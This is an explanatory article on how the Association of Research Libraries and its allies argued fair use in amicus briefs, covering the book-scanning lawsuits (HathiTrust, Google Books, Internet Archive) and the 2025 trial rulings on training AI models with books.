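# The Association of Research Libraries' court briefs, from book scanning to AI training

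## The library associations and the law of fair use

The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) is a nonprofit organization of large research libraries in the United States and Canada. For more than a decade it has told American courts how copyright law should treat the copying of books by machine, first in lawsuits over book scanning and, since August 2025, in lawsuits over the training of AI models. It does this through amicus briefs, which are written arguments from outsiders to a lawsuit, and usually files them together with the American Library Association (ALA). Most of the argument concerns fair use, the rule in section 107 of the US Copyright Act that permits some copying without the owner's permission.

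### ARL, ALA and the Library Copyright Alliance

ARL's members are the libraries and archives of major universities, federal agencies and large public institutions. Its mission includes shaping national and international policy, according to *Who We Are*. Libraries join by invitation, and in spring 2026 the members voted to invite the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the first in its state (*UNLV to Become Member of the Association of Research Libraries*, 2026). In September 2025, ARL put its membership at 127 in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), a court filing it signed with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group. That count is probably accurate to within one or two libraries, since Clemson Libraries' *Clemson to become 126th member of the Association of Research Libraries* gives a slightly lower figure for January 2026.

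ALA, which dates from 1876, is older and much broader than ARL. Its members are about 50,000 individual librarians, library trustees and supporters from libraries of every kind. On copyright, the two associations work through the Library Copyright Alliance (LCA), which describes itself as an effort towards "a unified voice and common strategy for the library community". Its records list five member associations in January 2009, including the American Association of Law Libraries. Only ALA and ARL remain members. The LCA also lobbies. In 2025, for example, it asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to exempt libraries from liability under a bill on digital replicas of people, and it objected to a bill that would have ended the Library of Congress's authority over the Copyright Office.

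The same brief may be credited to ARL and ALA in one place and to the Library Copyright Alliance (LCA) in another. The cover of the September 2025 brief concerning the legal research company Ross Intelligence lists ALA and ARL separately and omits the LCA. Yet the LCA lists that brief as its own, while ARL announced it as one that ARL had joined. For a Supreme Court brief that month on the liability of internet providers, Katherine Klosek, ARL's director of information policy, named ARL and ALA as two of the signers, but the LCA's list has only the LCA. For a 2026 brief on web links, Klosek wrote that ARL had joined "as part of" the alliance. The associations don't seem to follow a strict rule, and the same two organizations are behind the brief either way. The difference matters mainly to anyone counting ARL's filings, who has to search under both names and avoid counting one brief twice.

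### What an amicus brief can and cannot do

*Amicus curiae* is Latin for "friend of the court". Rule 29 of the appellate rules governs amicus briefs in federal appeals courts. The Second Circuit, the New York court that heard the appeals in all three book-scanning cases, posts the rule as *FRAP 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae*. The federal government and the states may file without consent or permission. Anyone else needs the consent of all the parties or the court's permission, and a group that asks for permission must explain its interest and why its points are relevant. The brief may be up to half as long as a party's main brief. Filers may not submit a reply brief, and they may speak at the hearing only if the court agrees. They must also disclose whether a party's lawyers wrote any of the brief or a party helped pay for it.

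The cover of an amicus brief must name the side the brief supports, if any. An amicus may support neither party, as the LCA did in the publishers' suit against the Internet Archive, where it asked the judges to word their decision so that it preserved libraries' fair use rights. Supporting neither party suits an organization that cares more about the wording of a ruling than about who wins.

An outsider with more at stake can try to intervene, which means joining the case as a party. Judge Allison Eid (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, presented a working draft of a rule that would reserve intervention on appeal for exceptional cases. Eid's committee reasoned that a group concerned only about the precedent a judgment might set should file as an amicus instead. That describes the libraries well. In the suit against Google, for instance, they had no money at risk,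 but a ruling that scanning a book to index it is unlawful would have affected them too.

Judges may ignore an amicus brief, and a court that rules the way an amicus asked may have reached that result without its help. A brief's influence is even harder to judge when many are filed. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023), a fair use case discussed again below, the justices received more than thirty amicus briefs taking several different positions. A court citing a brief, or using an argument or example that appears in it, is better evidence of influence. EFF (2025) reported that a federal appeals court used several examples from EFF's brief in a 2022 ruling on social media moderation. EFF has an interest in saying so, and the Supreme Court later vacated that ruling, but readers can check the claim by comparing the brief with the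 ruling.

### The four factors

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy a work, sell copies and make derivative works from it, such as translations and films. Fair use is the main general exception. Judges developed it during the nineteenth century, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act in 1976, intending to restate the existing doctrine and leave its scope alone. Section 107 opens with examples of purposes that may be fair, including criticism, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research. Then come four factors, which in plain words are these:

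1. What is the copier using the work for, and is that use commercial or for nonprofit education?
2. What kind of work is it? Fair use is harder to establish for a novel than for a factual book.
3. How much did the copier take, and how important was that part to the whole?
4. What does the use do to the owner's market, including the market for derivative works?

Suppose a university library owns a county history from 1965 that is out of print but still in copyright, and its pages are coming loose. The library scans the whole book and stores the file in case the paper copy fails. The scan is for preservation and not for sale, which helps the library on the first factor. The book is mostly factual, which helps on the second. Copying every page would normally count against the library on the third, but courts ask whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose, and preserving a book requires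 copying all of it. On the fourth factor, a file that nobody reads doesn't reduce the copyright owner's sales. If the library instead puts the same file on its website for anyone to download, readers can use it in place of the book, and the library's case becomes much weaker on the first and fourth factors.

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to weigh the four factors together, case by case, in light of copyright's purpose of promoting science and the arts, rather than apply a formula. Three other points in the opinion matter to libraries. First, if a use is fair, the copier needs no permission, and an owner's earlier refusal does not weigh against fair use. Second, a nonprofit educational purpose "does not insulate it from a finding of infringement", so a library's educational purpose is not enough on its own. Third, fair use is a defense,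 so the copier has to support it with evidence. The defendants in *Campbell* failed to win outright partly because they had offered no evidence about one of the markets at issue.

### Transformative use

Those defendants were the rap group 2 Live Crew, who had recorded a parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The publisher, Acuff-Rose, refused their offer to pay, but they released the parody anyway. It had sold nearly a quarter of a million copies by the time Acuff-Rose sued. An appeals court held that the parody's commercial purpose made it presumptively unfair, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

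The justices' main question under the first factor was whether a new work merely replaces the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". A work that does the latter is "transformative", a term the Court took from a 1990 article by Pierre Leval, a federal judge. The more transformative the use, the less its commercial nature counts against it. Parody qualifies easily because it has to imitate a song to comment on it. The Court did not make transformation a requirement, and it gave multiple copies for a classroom as the obvious exception. It sent the case back without declaring 2 Live Crew the winners, so that the lower courts could look at how much of the music the group had taken and at the market for rap versions of the song.

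The *Campbell* opinion also described a transformative work as one that alters the original with "new expression, meaning, or message". Artists could read this as protection for almost any reworking with a message of its own. The *Warhol* case tested that reading. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 for one-time use of a portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol then made 15 more works from the photograph. After Prince died in 2016, the Warhol Foundation licensed one of them to the publisher Condé Nast for a commemorative magazine for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing.

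The foundation argued that its image was transformative because it carried a new meaning. By seven votes to two, the Supreme Court held that new meaning alone does not settle the first factor. Almost any film adaptation adds meaning to a novel, and if that were enough, authors would lose their right to control adaptations. Judges must instead ask how far the purpose of the particular use differs from that of the original, and weigh that difference against the commercial nature of the use. Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's silkscreen had both served as portraits of Prince for magazine stories about him, and the foundation had licensed its image for money. When the purposes are that close and the use is commercial, the copier needs another good reason to copy. Justice Kagan, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, dissented, arguing that the majority had given too little weight to what Warhol created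 and that the decision would "make our world poorer".

*Warhol* tightened the test for fair use, though it hurt libraries less than it hurt artists. A scan adds no expression or message to a book, so libraries could never have relied much on that part of *Campbell*'s test. Their case rests on the purpose of the copying, which *Warhol* made central. The majority gave the example of a newspaper that reprinted a beauty queen's photograph, unaltered, to explain a controversy over her title, and treated this exact copy as having a transformative purpose. The majority also quoted with approval from Leval's appeals court ruling for Google in the book-scanning litigation, and accepted that copying may be justified where a new purpose reasonably requires it. Indexing every word of a book seems to require copying all of it.

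Other parts of the opinion are less favorable to them. The justices considered only the 2016 license and expressed no view on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the pictures. They wrote that the same copying may be fair for one purpose but not for another. So a library that lawfully scans a book for a search index cannot assume that it may use the scan for something else. If it lets an ordinary reader read the scan, the scan serves much the same purpose as the book. ARL has still stayed optimistic, and its notes on a briefing for congressional staff include a group of points headed "Fair Use Has Never Been Stronger" (ARL, 2025).

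### Why libraries copy

The oldest reason libraries copy works is preservation, because paper decays and collections burn or flood. ARL cited climate change, war and natural disasters when the LCA supported an exemption that lets libraries break digital locks to make preservation copies. Libraries also scan books to make them searchable, so that a reader can look for a name across a million volumes, which would be impossible in print. They also make copies for readers who are blind or otherwise unable to read print, who need digital text that software can read aloud or convert to braille.

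Congress has passed specific exceptions for some of what libraries do. Section 108 of the Copyright Act lets libraries make some copies for preservation and interlibrary loan, and section 121 allows copies for readers with print disabilities. It was long unclear whether section 121 covered university libraries. ARL's *Addendum* (2025) treats the question as settled by the 2014 HathiTrust ruling, one of the book-scanning decisions, and adds that a 2018 statute extended the exception to any disability that affects a person's vision or ability to read text. Libraries depend on fair use for uses that the specific exceptions don't cover.

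Libraries could ask permission instead of relying on fair use, and for one book this may work. It is mostly impractical for a collection of several million, because many of the books are out of print, their owners are hard to trace, and the search for an owner can easily cost more than the copy is worth. But fair use is uncertain, and a cautious librarian may copy less than the law allows. In 2012 ARL published a code of best practices to address this. According to School Library Journal's *New code of practice for Academic and Research Libraries* (2012), the code drew on interviews with 65 librarians and covered eight situations that recur in their work. The code is not law, but ARL maintains that judges consider a community's norms when they assess fair use.

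The later disputes concern copying on a much larger scale. Mass digitization means scanning whole library collections, including books still in copyright, without asking each copyright owner. Text and data mining means using software to find patterns or facts in large bodies of text. For example, a historian might count how often a word appears in each decade's novels without reading any of them. Printed books must be scanned and converted into text before software can search them. The results of mining, such as a count or a date, are facts, which copyright does not protect. But producing them requires a complete copy of every book, and the authors who sued HathiTrust and Google argued that making those copies was infringement.

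## What the libraries argued in the three book-scanning cases, and what the courts decided

The library associations backed the defendants in the first two book-scanning cases, HathiTrust and Google, and both won. They backed neither side in the third, which the Internet Archive lost. The results depended mostly on whether people could read the scanned books or only search them.

### Authors Guild v. HathiTrust

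Beginning in 2004, several research universities, including Michigan and California, let Google scan the books in their libraries and received copies of the scans. In 2008 thirteen universities announced a shared repository for those copies, called HathiTrust. By the time of the appeal ruling, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), it had 80 member institutions and more than ten million works. HathiTrust allowed three uses of the books still in copyright:

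- Anyone could search the whole collection for a word. The results gave the pages on which the word appeared and how many times, but showed no text from the book.
- Readers with a certified print disability could read whole books. Only Michigan offered this at the time.
- A member library could make a replacement if its own copy was lost, destroyed or stolen and it couldn't buy another at a fair price.

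The Authors Guild, other authors' associations and a group of individual writers sued in 2011. They asked the court to impound the scans until Congress passed a law on the subject, rather than to destroy them, which is the usual remedy. The National Federation of the Blind and several print-disabled readers joined the case to defend their access to the scans.

The library associations filed three briefs, and EFF signed only one of them. In April 2012, ARL, ALA and the Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), a division of ALA, told the trial judge that the authors' reading of the law would hamper ordinary library work, such as lending books and providing internet access (ARL, 2012). On July 6, the three associations and EFF filed *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2012) in support of HathiTrust. On appeal, the associations filed *Brief Amici Curiae* (2013), dated June 3, without EFF. EFF,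 Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2013) filed their own brief a day later.

In *HathiTrust Summary Judgment Motions* (2012), a post on his blog The Laboratorium, the law professor James Grimmelmann called the July brief "more a collection of points than a single sustained argument". Its main theme was public benefit. The associations and EFF argued that HathiTrust was so useful to scholars, and cost authors so little, that both the first and fourth fair use factors favored it. They said libraries could not pay for licenses instead, because the median research library budget had fallen from $24 million to $22.7 million between 2008 and 2010, while spending on journals had risen 379 percent since 1986. They also blamed the Authors Guild for part of the situation it was complaining about, because it had sued Google in 2005 without seeking an early order to stop the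 scanning, and in 2008 had agreed to a settlement that would have let libraries pool the scans in much the same way.

On appeal the associations began with section 108, the exception that allows libraries to make certain copies. The authors had first argued that section 108 listed all the copying a library could do. By the time of the appeal they argued only that copying beyond its limits should weigh heavily against fair use. The associations replied that, under section 108's own terms, nothing in the section "in any way affects the right of fair use". They added that the authors' position would call other library copying into question. A web browser copies each page it displays, so people using library computers make enormous numbers of copies that section 108 doesn't mention. The Library of Congress, which houses the Copyright Office, itself relies on fair use to post items whose owners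 it can't find. The rest of the brief defended digital preservation and research by computer, and argued that university libraries qualify under section 121, the exception for readers with print disabilities.

The authors had better arguments than the one about section 108. They said that a market for licensing books for search might develop, and that HathiTrust would prevent it by searching the books for free. They also said hackers might steal the scans and release millions of books at once, which would ruin the market for the originals. Publishers, film studios, the Associated Press and a journalists' society filed in support of them, according to Managing IP's *Academics file amicus brief backing libraries over Google Books*. The publishers added that Congress had never meant fair use to cover copying on this scale and should decide the matter itself. The libraries pointed out that Congress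 had failed to pass even a modest bill on orphan works, whose owners can't be found. On scale, they noted that Americans recorded hundreds of millions of hours of television a week under a 1984 Supreme Court ruling on home taping.

In June 2014 the Second Circuit held that HathiTrust's search function was fair use. Judge Barrington Parker called a searchable database "a quintessentially transformative use", because a list of page numbers has little in common with the book and authors don't write books for the purpose of making them searchable. The court found it reasonable to copy whole books because search requires it, and accepted HathiTrust's four copies, on two servers and two backup tapes, as protection against data loss. In assessing market harm, the fourth fair use factor, the judges counted only the harm a use does by substituting for the original. A bad review may reduce a book's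 sales, for example, but copyright gives the author no claim for that loss. Search results don't replace a book either, so lost fees for search licenses were irrelevant, even if libraries would have paid them. The authors had offered almost nothing to rebut the evidence about HathiTrust's security, and the judges treated a breach as speculative, though they left open a future claim based on different evidence.

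The judges reached the same conclusion as the associations on section 108. In a footnote they quoted the clause preserving fair use, then went on to the four factors. They didn't cite the associations' brief, and may well not have needed it, since the clause is so plain. They were less receptive to the argument from public benefit. The trial judge, Harold Baer, had relied partly on HathiTrust's "invaluable" contribution to knowledge, and the appeals court corrected him: "Added value or utility is not the test." The court looked instead at whether the use had a new function and did not substitute for the book. That test helped the libraries in this case, but under it they could not defend a future project merely by showing that it was useful.

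The appeals court also held that giving print-disabled readers access to the books was fair use, but it disagreed with Baer that this use was transformative, because a blind reader uses a book for the purpose its author intended. An unauthorized translation likewise brings a book to new readers without being transformative. But a use can be fair without being transformative, and both the Supreme Court and the congressional committee behind the 1976 Act had given copying for a blind person as an example of fair use. The market for accessible books was also so small that authors commonly gave up their royalties. This part of the ruling also allowed HathiTrust to keep images of the pages, which search doesn't require but some disabled readers need to see charts and pictures.

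Because they had found fair use, the judges expressly declined to decide whether section 121 applied. ARL has since treated the 2014 ruling as settling that section 121 covers university libraries, but only Baer, in his trial ruling, had held that it does.

The appeals court did not decide whether replacement copies are fair use. It vacated Baer's approval of them because nothing showed that any plaintiff held the copyright in a book that a library might need to replace, and it sent the question of standing back to the trial court. The parties settled the remaining claim in January 2015. In the Internet Archive case, ALA and ARL (2023) told the same appeals court that it had found "facilitating preservation" to be a fair use in 2014. That overstates the ruling, which accepted backup copies in support of search but did not approve preservation as a purpose of its own.

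### Authors Guild v. Google

Google kept its own copies of the scans and used them for a public search service. Unlike HathiTrust, it was a company that hoped to profit, and it showed readers "snippets" of a few lines around the search term. The Authors Guild and several writers sued Google in 2005. The parties agreed on a settlement in 2008, but Judge Denny Chin rejected it in 2011, and the case turned to fair use.

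ALA, ACRL, ARL and EFF filed their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2012) in support of Google on August 1, less than a month after their joint brief for HathiTrust. They agreed about fair use, though they had disagreed about the settlement. EFF had objected that the settlement didn't protect readers' privacy. The library associations hadn't opposed it, but they had worried that Google would overcharge for subscriptions and had asked the court to supervise it closely.

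Much of the brief came from an informal survey of librarians. The library director at Leech Lake Tribal College in Minnesota, whose library had very little money, called Google's service "indispensable" for finding out whether a source existed. At the University of Guam, where an interlibrary loan could take weeks, librarians used it to identify the chapter they needed, which they could then get in a day or two. Other librarians described checking quotations, or said that students and colleagues had bought books they found through a search. The respondents were not a representative sample, and a librarian who disliked the service had little reason to reply. But the survey gave the judge concrete evidence of how people used the service, which the parties were less well placed to collect.

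The associations and EFF relied on a 2007 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states, which had allowed Google to show thumbnails of copyrighted photographs in its image search. They compared snippets to thumbnails, since both direct the user to the original. They conceded that Google had a commercial motive but argued that this shouldn't decide the case. They also rejected the claim that Google should have bought licenses, replying that nobody could pay for licenses on millions of books. They called the claim circular because any copier who doesn't pay deprives the owner of a fee, and no use could ever be fair if that missing fee counted as harm.

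Chin ruled for Google in November 2013. He cited the libraries' brief to support his description of Google Books as an essential research tool that helps librarians find sources, makes interlibrary loans more efficient and makes citations easier to check. He also cited it for the fact that librarians teach students to use the service. This is the clearest sign in the three cases that a library brief affected a judge's reasoning. Chin relied on the libraries for facts about research, and on the parties and earlier cases for the law.

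The associations supported Google again on appeal in 2014. The Second Circuit affirmed Chin's ruling in October 2015, in an opinion by Pierre Leval, the judge whose article had introduced the idea of transformative use. He found the search function highly transformative, as the court had in HathiTrust. Snippets were a harder question because they show the author's own words. Leval concluded that they make search more useful by letting a reader see whether a book uses a term in the relevant sense. For example, someone searching for "Hawking" can tell whether a book is about the physicist or about birds of prey.

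Leval relied heavily on the limits Google had built into the snippets:

- Each snippet was about an eighth of a page, and a search showed no more than three from any book.
- Repeating a search produced the same snippets, so a reader could not collect more by trying again.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page, and one whole page in every ten.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all that a reader wanted.
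- It removed a book from snippet view if the owner asked.

Researchers working for the authors spent weeks on searches and recovered only about 16 percent of the text, in scattered pieces. Leval accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales, but he thought most of these would be to readers who wanted a single fact, such as a date, and copyright doesn't protect facts. A service that displayed longer or continuous passages might therefore have lost. Leval wrote that the case tested the boundaries of fair use.

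He also agreed with the libraries about profit. Newspapers, book reviews and parodies are usually commercial too, and the court saw no reason for Google's profit motive to outweigh its "highly convincing transformative purpose" (quoted in EFF's account of the ruling). Google also acted lawfully in giving the libraries scans, because each library received copies of books it already owned and had agreed to use them lawfully.

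The authors made their best argument in their petition to the Supreme Court. The Authors Guild (2015) argued that Google had added no "new expression, meaning, or message", the words *Campbell* had used to describe a transformative work. It said Google had copied millions of books word for word for a search engine that made money, and had given the libraries digital copies in return while the authors got nothing. It also said that the federal appeals courts were divided on whether such copying could be transformative. The objection was serious, since *Campbell* concerned a new song and Google had made only an index. But under the Guild's reading, even an ordinary web search engine would have trouble defending its copies as transformative. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016, which left Leval's ruling in place without endorsing it.

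### Hachette v. Internet Archive

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library in San Francisco, scanned printed books and lent the scans to the public for free, a practice it called controlled digital lending. Under this practice, a library lends no more copies of a book at a time, print and digital combined, than the number of printed copies it owns. Librarians call this the "owned to loaned" ratio. For example, a library that owns two printed copies of a novel can scan one and lend the scan to two people while both printed copies stay on the shelf. Software stops borrowers from keeping or sharing the file, and the scan becomes available again when a loan ends.

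The Archive stretched this model by counting printed copies held by partner libraries towards its own total and by lending to people who were not patrons of those libraries. In March 2020, when the pandemic had closed most libraries, it dropped the one-to-one limit for about twelve weeks. Hachette, HarperCollins, Wiley and Penguin Random House sued that June over 127 books. In March 2023 Judge John Koeltl ruled for the publishers on all four factors, and his reasoning covered the ordinary one-to-one lending as well as the emergency program.

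ALA and ARL filed their appeal brief on December 22, 2023, supporting neither party and taking no position on whether the Archive's lending was fair overall. They mainly disputed Koeltl's finding that the lending was commercial. The Archive charged borrowers nothing, but Koeltl had reasoned that it gained donations, members and standing among libraries by using the books without paying the customary price. The associations argued that nearly every user of a work benefits from it somehow, so this reasoning would make nearly every use commercial, including uses by schools and libraries.

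The associations argued that Koeltl had overlooked the Second Circuit's own test. In a 1994 case about photocopying at the oil company Texaco, the court had described commercial exploitation as a copier "directly and exclusively" acquiring "conspicuous financial rewards" from the copying. Koeltl had relied instead on a Supreme Court case about *The Nation*, a magazine that printed excerpts from President Ford's unpublished memoir. The associations pointed out that *The Nation* had sold the excerpts, in a trade where magazines customarily pay for them. They also cited an appeals court in Atlanta that had rejected the broader reading in a case about course readings at Georgia State University. They asked the judges to keep the decision narrow if the publishers won, and in particular to distinguish books that no publisher offers in digital form.

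HathiTrust filed a separate brief on the same day, also for neither party, and another group of library organizations and librarians filed its own. HathiTrust (2023) shared the associations' objection about commerciality, but its main complaint was that Koeltl had treated the Archive's practices as controlled digital lending in general. During the pandemic, HathiTrust had given members' patrons online access to books that their own closed libraries held in print, and it did not want a ruling about the Archive to condemn that service. It also accused Koeltl of presuming market harm without evidence.

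The publishers called controlled digital lending a "manufactured" doctrine, since nothing in the Copyright Act allows a library to exchange a printed copy for a digital one. Their best argument was that libraries already paid for licenses to lend ebooks, in what Koeltl called a "thriving" market, and that publishers didn't price printed books on the assumption that buyers would also lend them in digital form. A paper book wears out and has to travel between readers, while a scan can go to a new reader anywhere as soon as the last loan ends. The one-to-one ratio limits how many people can read a book at once but doesn't remove these differences.

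In September 2024 the Second Circuit ruled for the publishers but disagreed with Koeltl about commerciality. The Archive was a nonprofit that lent books for free, and the judges found the connection between its lending and its donations too weak to make the lending commercial. They worried that ruling otherwise would make it hard for any nonprofit to raise money while relying on fair use. ALA and ARL had argued for this finding on similar grounds. Their brief may have helped, but HathiTrust noted that the Archive and other outside groups had made the point at greater length, so it's hard to credit any one of them.

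The Archive won that point but still lost the first factor. The judges held that its lending was not transformative, because people borrowed the scans to read them, just as they would the printed books or the publishers' ebooks. In the judges' view, converting a book from paper to a digital file added nothing new, and making lending more convenient did not give the books a new purpose. HathiTrust's service for print-disabled readers had been found fair even though it was not transformative either. But Congress had clearly supported that use and publishers barely served that market, and neither was true of the Archive's lending.

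Market harm was the more damaging factor. The Archive had to show that its lending did not hurt the publishers, but the judges were not convinced by its expert studies of sales and library ebook loans. The publishers had produced no sales study of their own, but the judges thought it reasonable to infer harm when a free copy of the whole book competes with a licensed one, especially if other organizations did the same. Lost license fees had not counted in the HathiTrust case because a search result doesn't replace a book, but they counted here because the scan did. HathiTrust's complaint about presumed harm therefore had little effect, though HathiTrust had identified a real weakness in the evidence.

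The libraries got only part of the narrow ruling they had wanted. The judges asked whether a nonprofit may scan whole books and lend them free online without permission, one loan for each printed copy owned, and answered no. That answer would seem to cover many library programs besides the Archive's. But the publishers offered ebook licenses for all the books in the suit. Koeltl had limited his order to books available as ebooks, and had said that he was not deciding whether the absence of a license would change the analysis. The Archive did not ask the Supreme Court to review the case, so that question is still open. It could matter a great deal to research libraries, because HathiTrust estimated that at least 80 percent of the copyrighted books in its collection were out of print, and that most of those had no digital license to buy.

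## How the book-scanning rulings became an argument for text mining and AI training

AI companies and the library associations defend the training of language models with reasoning that comes largely from the HathiTrust and Google rulings. Copyright protects an author's expression, but not the facts and ideas in a book or the patterns of ordinary language. Software has to copy the whole text to extract them, and the Second Circuit accepted such copying as reasonable for search. A copy that never shows readers the author's expression doesn't replace the book, and making it is normally fair use. Appeals court rulings support the argument up to this point. Its defenders add that training a model is the same kind of copying, but no appeals court has yet decided whether that is true of a model that writes text.

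Lawyers call this kind of copying non-expressive use. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has developed the idea since 2009 in his work on "copy-reliant" technology, which has to copy works to analyze them. By his account, courts have repeatedly found fair use where a machine copies expression as an intermediate step and doesn't ordinarily pass it on to the public. His examples include search engines, software that checks student essays for plagiarism, and companies that copied a game console's code to learn how to make compatible games.

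### One novel, four uses

Suppose a university library owns a 1985 novel that is still in copyright. The table covers the novel's use in a search index, a snippet display, a word-frequency study and the training of a language model.

| Use | Copying | What the public sees | Market at risk | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | The whole novel, scanned and turned into text | Page numbers and word counts | Fees for search licenses | HathiTrust (2014), Google (2015) |
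| Snippet display | The same scan | A few lines around the search term | A few sales, mostly to people checking a fact | Google (2015) |
| Word-frequency study | The same scan | A chart drawn from thousands of books | Fees for text-mining licenses | Google (2015), for Google's own tool |
| Training a language model | The whole text, copied while building and processing the training data | The model's answers, mostly in new wording, with an occasional passage from the novel | Fees for training licenses, and sales lost to AI-written novels | Trial court rulings only |

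All four uses require a complete copy, so the amount copied doesn't distinguish them. Snippets differ from the other three because they show readers the novelist's own sentences, which makes them an expressive use. Judge Leval approved them because Google showed so little of the text. His reasoning about snippets is probably a better guide than his reasoning about search for judging a model that sometimes repeats its training data.

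Google offered a tool that charts how often a word or phrase appears in the books of each period, and Leval also treated this as part of Google's transformative purpose. In the trial ruling, Judge Chin had given the example of comparing "the United States is" with "the United States are" over time, which he took from a brief by digital humanities scholars that Sag helped to write. A court would probably reach the same result for a professor who ran the same count on a library's scans, because the facts are so close.

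The book-scanning rulings cover word counts but not language models, so applying them to AI training is an argument by analogy. The two technologies are more closely related than they look. Early language models were little more than tables of which words tend to follow which, though a program could use one to write crude sentences. A modern model learns far richer patterns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times and adjusting itself after each prediction. The legal difference is larger, because a word count gives the public information about books, while a model's answer usually gives no information about the novels it was trained on and may be a story that someone reads instead of them.

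### What the library associations said outside court

The associations extended the argument to AI early. In June 2023 the Library Copyright Alliance said in *LCA Principles for Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that existing law was "fully capable" of dealing with AI "without amendment". *Library Copyright Alliance Principles for Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, a repost by Currier (2024), cites "well-established precedent" for the view that copying works to train a language model "generally is a fair use". The LCA reasoned that a single work contributes almost nothing to a model trained on millions, so paying each owner would be neither appropriate nor feasible. But it said that a model's output infringes copyright if it is substantially similar to a work's protected expression, and that the owner can then sue.

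The LCA's post *US Copyright Act Can Address AI without Amendment* criticized policymakers who wanted new legal frameworks or licensing schemes. The alliance made the same case to the Copyright Office in October 2023, in *LCA Comments on the Inquiry Concerning AI and Copyright* (2023). ARL went a little further in January 2024 by leaving the word "generally" out of the title of a post by Katherine Klosek and Marjory Blumenthal, which Currier (2024) lists as *Training Generative AI Models on Copyrighted Works Is Fair Use*. Klosek and Blumenthal were more careful by November 2025. The announcement of their talk, *Revisiting the Library Copyright Alliance Principles on Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), described it as covering legal questions that the courts had not settled.

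According to *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, university researchers were the first to train models on very large and varied collections, including many copyrighted works. Research libraries therefore have their own reason to care about a rule against unlicensed training, which could affect scholars as well as companies unless courts treated academic work differently.

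The LCA has also helped to win a narrow right to mine texts. Many ebooks and films carry digital locks, and section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids breaking them, even for a use that would otherwise be fair. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. In 2021 the LCA, the American Association of University Professors and Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, won one for text and data mining. It lets researchers at nonprofit universities break the locks on works their university has lawfully acquired, as long as the university keeps the copies secure and the researchers look at the text only to check their results. The 2024 renewal let researchers at other nonprofit institutions use these collections too, but the exemption doesn't help companies that train commercial models. The Copyright Office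 relied on the scanning rulings when it recommended the exemption, which in effect puts the principle of non-expressive use into a regulation.

### Bartz and Kadrey

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, that training language models on books was fair use. They disagreed about pirated copies and competition from AI-written books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on a suit by three writers against Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, and had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup considered the copies used to train particular models separately from those kept in a permanent central library. He called the training transformative, "spectacularly so". According to the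 US Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he also approved the scans of purchased books, because they replaced the printed copies and Anthropic did not redistribute them. That is consistent with the Internet Archive ruling, since the Archive lent its scans to readers. But Alsup found that all four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library, and the case later settled.

Meta, too, had taken books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), from the same court, Judge Vince Chhabria declined to judge the downloads separately from the training they were for. He cited Leval, who had judged Google's scans by the searchable database they were made for, and noted that Alsup had taken the opposite approach. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating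 the World, reproduces the passage. Leval's ruling supports Chhabria's method, but Leval never had to decide whether a good purpose can excuse an illegal source, because Google scanned books from library shelves.

Chhabria did not accept Google Books as a precedent for everything Meta had done. Meta argued that it had used only the "functional elements" of the books. According to Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, he answered that a search database works the same way whatever its books contain, while a language model learns from word choice, word order and syntax, which are products of the author's creativity. This is a difficulty for the idea of non-expressive use, because a model can benefit from an author's expression without repeating it. In his analysis, though, this affected only the second factor, the nature of the work. He still found the training "highly transformative",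 because people use Meta's Llama models to translate, edit emails and write code, whereas they read books for entertainment or education.

He also relied on evidence that Llama produced no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even when experts tried to extract its training data. That was far less than researchers had pieced together from Google's snippets. But the 50-word figure covers only the plaintiffs' books. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that one Llama model had memorized a few famous titles almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but not most of the books they tested. A plaintiff who owned the copyright to one of those titles would have a stronger case.

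Neither ruling binds other judges. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) reported no immediate appeal of the fair use ruling in Kadrey as of July. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Ross in September 2026, but its judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. On November 5, Williams (2026) still described the question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. More trial court rulings may come soon. At an October hearing, a California judge seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defense in a suit over song lyrics, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. A hearing in the authors' case against the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML is scheduled for December 18, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the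 authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

### Market dilution

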